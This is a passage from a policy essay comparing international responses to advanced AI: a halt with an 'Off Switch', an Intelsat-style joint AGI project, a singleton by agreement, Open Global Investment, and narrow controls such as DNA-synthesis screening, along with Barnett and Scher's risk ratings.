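Scher and colleagues thought their proposed limits would have been enough in late 2025, but they accepted that governments were unwilling to adopt them. The AI warning channel that Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026 is still far from mutual inspection. A halt gets harder with each year of delay, because there are more chips to find and the algorithms improve. It would become much harder if someone trained an AI that could automate AI research, because governments would then have to control how people used it.

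Governments could prepare to halt AI development before they agreed that a halt was necessary. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the laws, institutions and monitoring technology needed for this an "Off Switch". Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close could still support having one. Katzke and Futerman describe a useful next step, in which a state credibly promises to hold back if its rival does too. In the trust dilemma they describe, that promise would give the rival a reason to make the same one.

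The United States and China would hold most of the power under MIRI's treaty, through an executive council that could later admit other states. The council would not be a singleton, because the two countries could restrain each other and their joint authority would cover only AI. But governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence. That is a good argument against a race, but it does not show that a halt is better than the other alternatives.

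A halt would be fairly easy to reverse because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and governments can prevent misuse. Some harms would be permanent, including the deaths of people whom better AI might have saved. A sudden collapse of the halt would also risk a computing overhang.

### A joint international project

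Governments could also build AGI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that someone on an international AI staff might steal the models, whereas theft is not a serious problem in fundamental physics. A CERN for AGI would also need huge public funding, and companies and states could still compete with it unless governments agreed to prevent this.

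Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a more detailed design, modeled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The allies would have some bargaining power because several make essential equipment for chip factories. Members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban all other training of frontier models. Non-member countries that accepted the same ban would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity, while the rest would lose all trade in AI.

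The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI, would require two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The proposal reserves 23% of the equity for new members, including companies, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of that equity and vote shares were calculated among countries only, the American share would rise to about 68%. That would exceed two-thirds, so the United States would need other countries only to meet the six-founder requirement.

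Two technical safeguards are meant to prevent an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding members could use switches to shut the data centres down. If possible, engineers would also encrypt the AI model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could unlock it unless six of them agreed. These safeguards would protect a stored model better than one already running in an American data centre, where soldiers might be able to disable the switch.

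Intelsat's history suggests that a small group could start such a project fairly quickly. President Kennedy invited other countries to join a satellite system in 1961, and the first members signed an interim agreement in 1964, though the permanent agreement did not take effect until 1973. The interim agreement came quickly partly because the United States dominated the early organisation and because satellites did not threaten the independence of countries that stayed out.

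This design would not fully avoid a race. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down safely later. The project would invite China to join, but not as a founder. If China refused, its leaders might see the project as little different from the United States racing with its allies' support.

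### A singleton by agreement

If the joint project succeeded, it could become a singleton. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that its governing board would probably decide whose instructions the AGI followed. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might control a system that could run almost the entire economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The founders could unintentionally create a world government. This is less likely if AI improves slowly, or if the project depends on outsiders who can make credible threats.

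Such a singleton would have its founders' consent, but the nine countries have only about 9% of the world's population. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a worldwide democracy. It also suggests a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate. The draft treaty sets the deadline for renegotiation at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. By then the board might be strong enough to ignore the deadline, so the other founders would need to keep real power over the computers throughout.

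Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance could share benefits more equally, which is a reason to negotiate early. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Both would probably prefer a guaranteed 50, because the first 50 would improve people's lives more than the second 50. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. A country that expects to win will demand more than half, which may be one reason Forethought proposes 52% for the United States.

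Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that states could prevent catastrophic coordination failures between them by improving their existing institutions, or by allowing one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage that it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. A joint project might do both, but its members would have to agree on what counts as an emergency before they gained the power to respond to one.

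### Open Global Investment

Bostrom tentatively prefers a model he calls Open Global Investment. One or more companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with very high conviction.

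The model relies on long-tested company and property law, so it would be much faster to set up than a new treaty organisation. Foreign investors would share in the profits and have some influence over the project, which might make their governments less eager to race or attack. Anthropic's stock market listing came close to this arrangement, although its founders kept voting control.

Bostrom argues that the model would spread ownership more equally than an American government project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. An American project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes. This comparison measures wealth better than power, because he would allow some shares to have 1,000 votes each and others only one. If 1% of the shares had 1,000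 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes.

Investors also need protection from the host government. A company could place data centres in several countries and design them to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending them coded messages. If nine governments took part and the data centres needed messages from at least four, it would take six governments withholding their messages to shut them down. This could make seizing the company less attractive, although a government that captured the equipment might find a way around the code.

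Forethought objects that company boards were not designed to govern political power. After AGI arrived, a chief executive might deceive or ignore the directors. If the government stepped in to prevent this, it might set up a national project in a hurry. Bostrom accepts that rival countries could still build their own AGI, and that ordinary regulation might be too slow, so officials might have to work inside the company and make decisions as events unfolded. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

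Until then, shareholders could replace directors and governments could change the rules, so people would have several ways to correct mistakes. But the model would not stop a race unless the government also suppressed the company's competitors. That would give the company more time for safety, but also more power over everyone else.

### Narrow powers over particular dangers

Governments could give several international bodies limited powers over particular dangers instead of setting up one supreme authority. One such danger is the misuse of custom DNA, which laboratories can order from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier checks who the customer is, compares the order with the DNA of known dangerous organisms, and has an expert review any match. A group of leading suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009, but no worldwide treaty requires it.

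Voluntary checks leave large gaps. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them. Even much better checks would not be enough if suppliers worked separately. If each of 38 suppliers had an independent 95% chance of stopping a dangerous order, someone who tried them all would have about an 86% chance of getting the order filled. If suppliers shared every refusal immediately, the same person might get only one try, with a 5% chance of success.

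An international body could license suppliers of synthetic DNA, require them to share records of the orders they refuse, and test them with disguised orders. Member countries could refuse to trade with unlicensed suppliers, much as members of the Montreal Protocol limited trade in CFCs with non-members. Governments would also need rules for the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. These controls could be ready sooner than a halt to AI because most of the methods already exist and legitimate customers would lose little.

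The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives an international body similar powers. It has greatly reduced the stock of chemical weapons but has not reliably stopped determined governments from using them. Since 1997 its inspectors have visited civilian factories as well as military sites, and in 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But international investigators concluded that Syria used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after it joined. Members can demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the first 25 years.

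Narrow bodies would be easier to correct than a singleton. Members could change a bad rule for DNA suppliers without disrupting nuclear inspections, and no single body could easily take over the world. But these bodies would protect only against known dangers, and states might need years to set up a body for a new one. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, they might not have that long. MIRI's proposed halt is also a narrow power, though it would affect a much larger industry than DNA synthesis.

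### Four scenarios compared

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, countries build the Off Switch and later use it for a halt. In the US National Project, the United States races to establish control over AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles today's private competition with limited regulation, while Threat of Sabotage is similar to mutual assured AI malfunction. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

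| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two MIRI researchers who expect superintelligence to escape human control by default. Someone who thinks alignment is easier would rate the National Project and Light-Touch as less dangerous. The halt looks best partly because its low risk ratings assume that countries establish it, which Barnett and Scher say would be difficult. They also call it an incomplete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to develop AI afterwards.

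The other alternatives do not fit neatly into the table. Open Global Investment with several companies is close to Light-Touch, though foreign ownership might reduce the risk of war. A US-led joint project would have many of the National Project's dangers, but its members could make a dictatorship less likely. Narrow controls on DNA would reduce misuse under any of the four scenarios, so governments have good reason to adopt them.

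### The institutions a race needs

Supporters of a race can object that all these plans rely on the institutions that, according to premise 2, are failing. States have never added inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention, yet MIRI's plan would need them to accept far more intrusive inspections of a much more valuable industry. A joint project requires governments to share their most important secrets. Open Global Investment requires a government to keep its promise to a company that may become more powerful than the government. This objection is strongest if superintelligence is only a few years away.

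But a race also relies on institutions. The laboratory has to protect its models from foreign spies, and even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its bomb designs secret. Courts, legislators and officials have to keep the people who command the AI within the law, although those people may soon need little help from other people. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project built quickly and in secret would lack democratic oversight even if it won. Diplomats would also need to persuade rival governments not to attack the project, by convincing them that the winner will not use its power against them.

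The evidence that would expose a secret AI project to rivals would also help treaty inspectors. If large projects are as hard to hide as Katzke and Futerman expect, inspectors can more easily verify a halt, and rivals can more easily attack a leading project. A treaty would be harder to enforce if large projects could stay hidden, but then a state in a race also couldn't tell how far ahead it was or which sites it would have to disable.

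A race might need one country's institutions to work well for a few years, while a halt might need those of many countries to work for decades. This favors a race, but only if the leader can protect its AI and avoid a war. The alternatives can also be useful without working perfectly. If a halt collapsed after ten years, researchers would still have gained ten years to work on safety, whereas a single theft near the end of a race could give a rival the finished AI.
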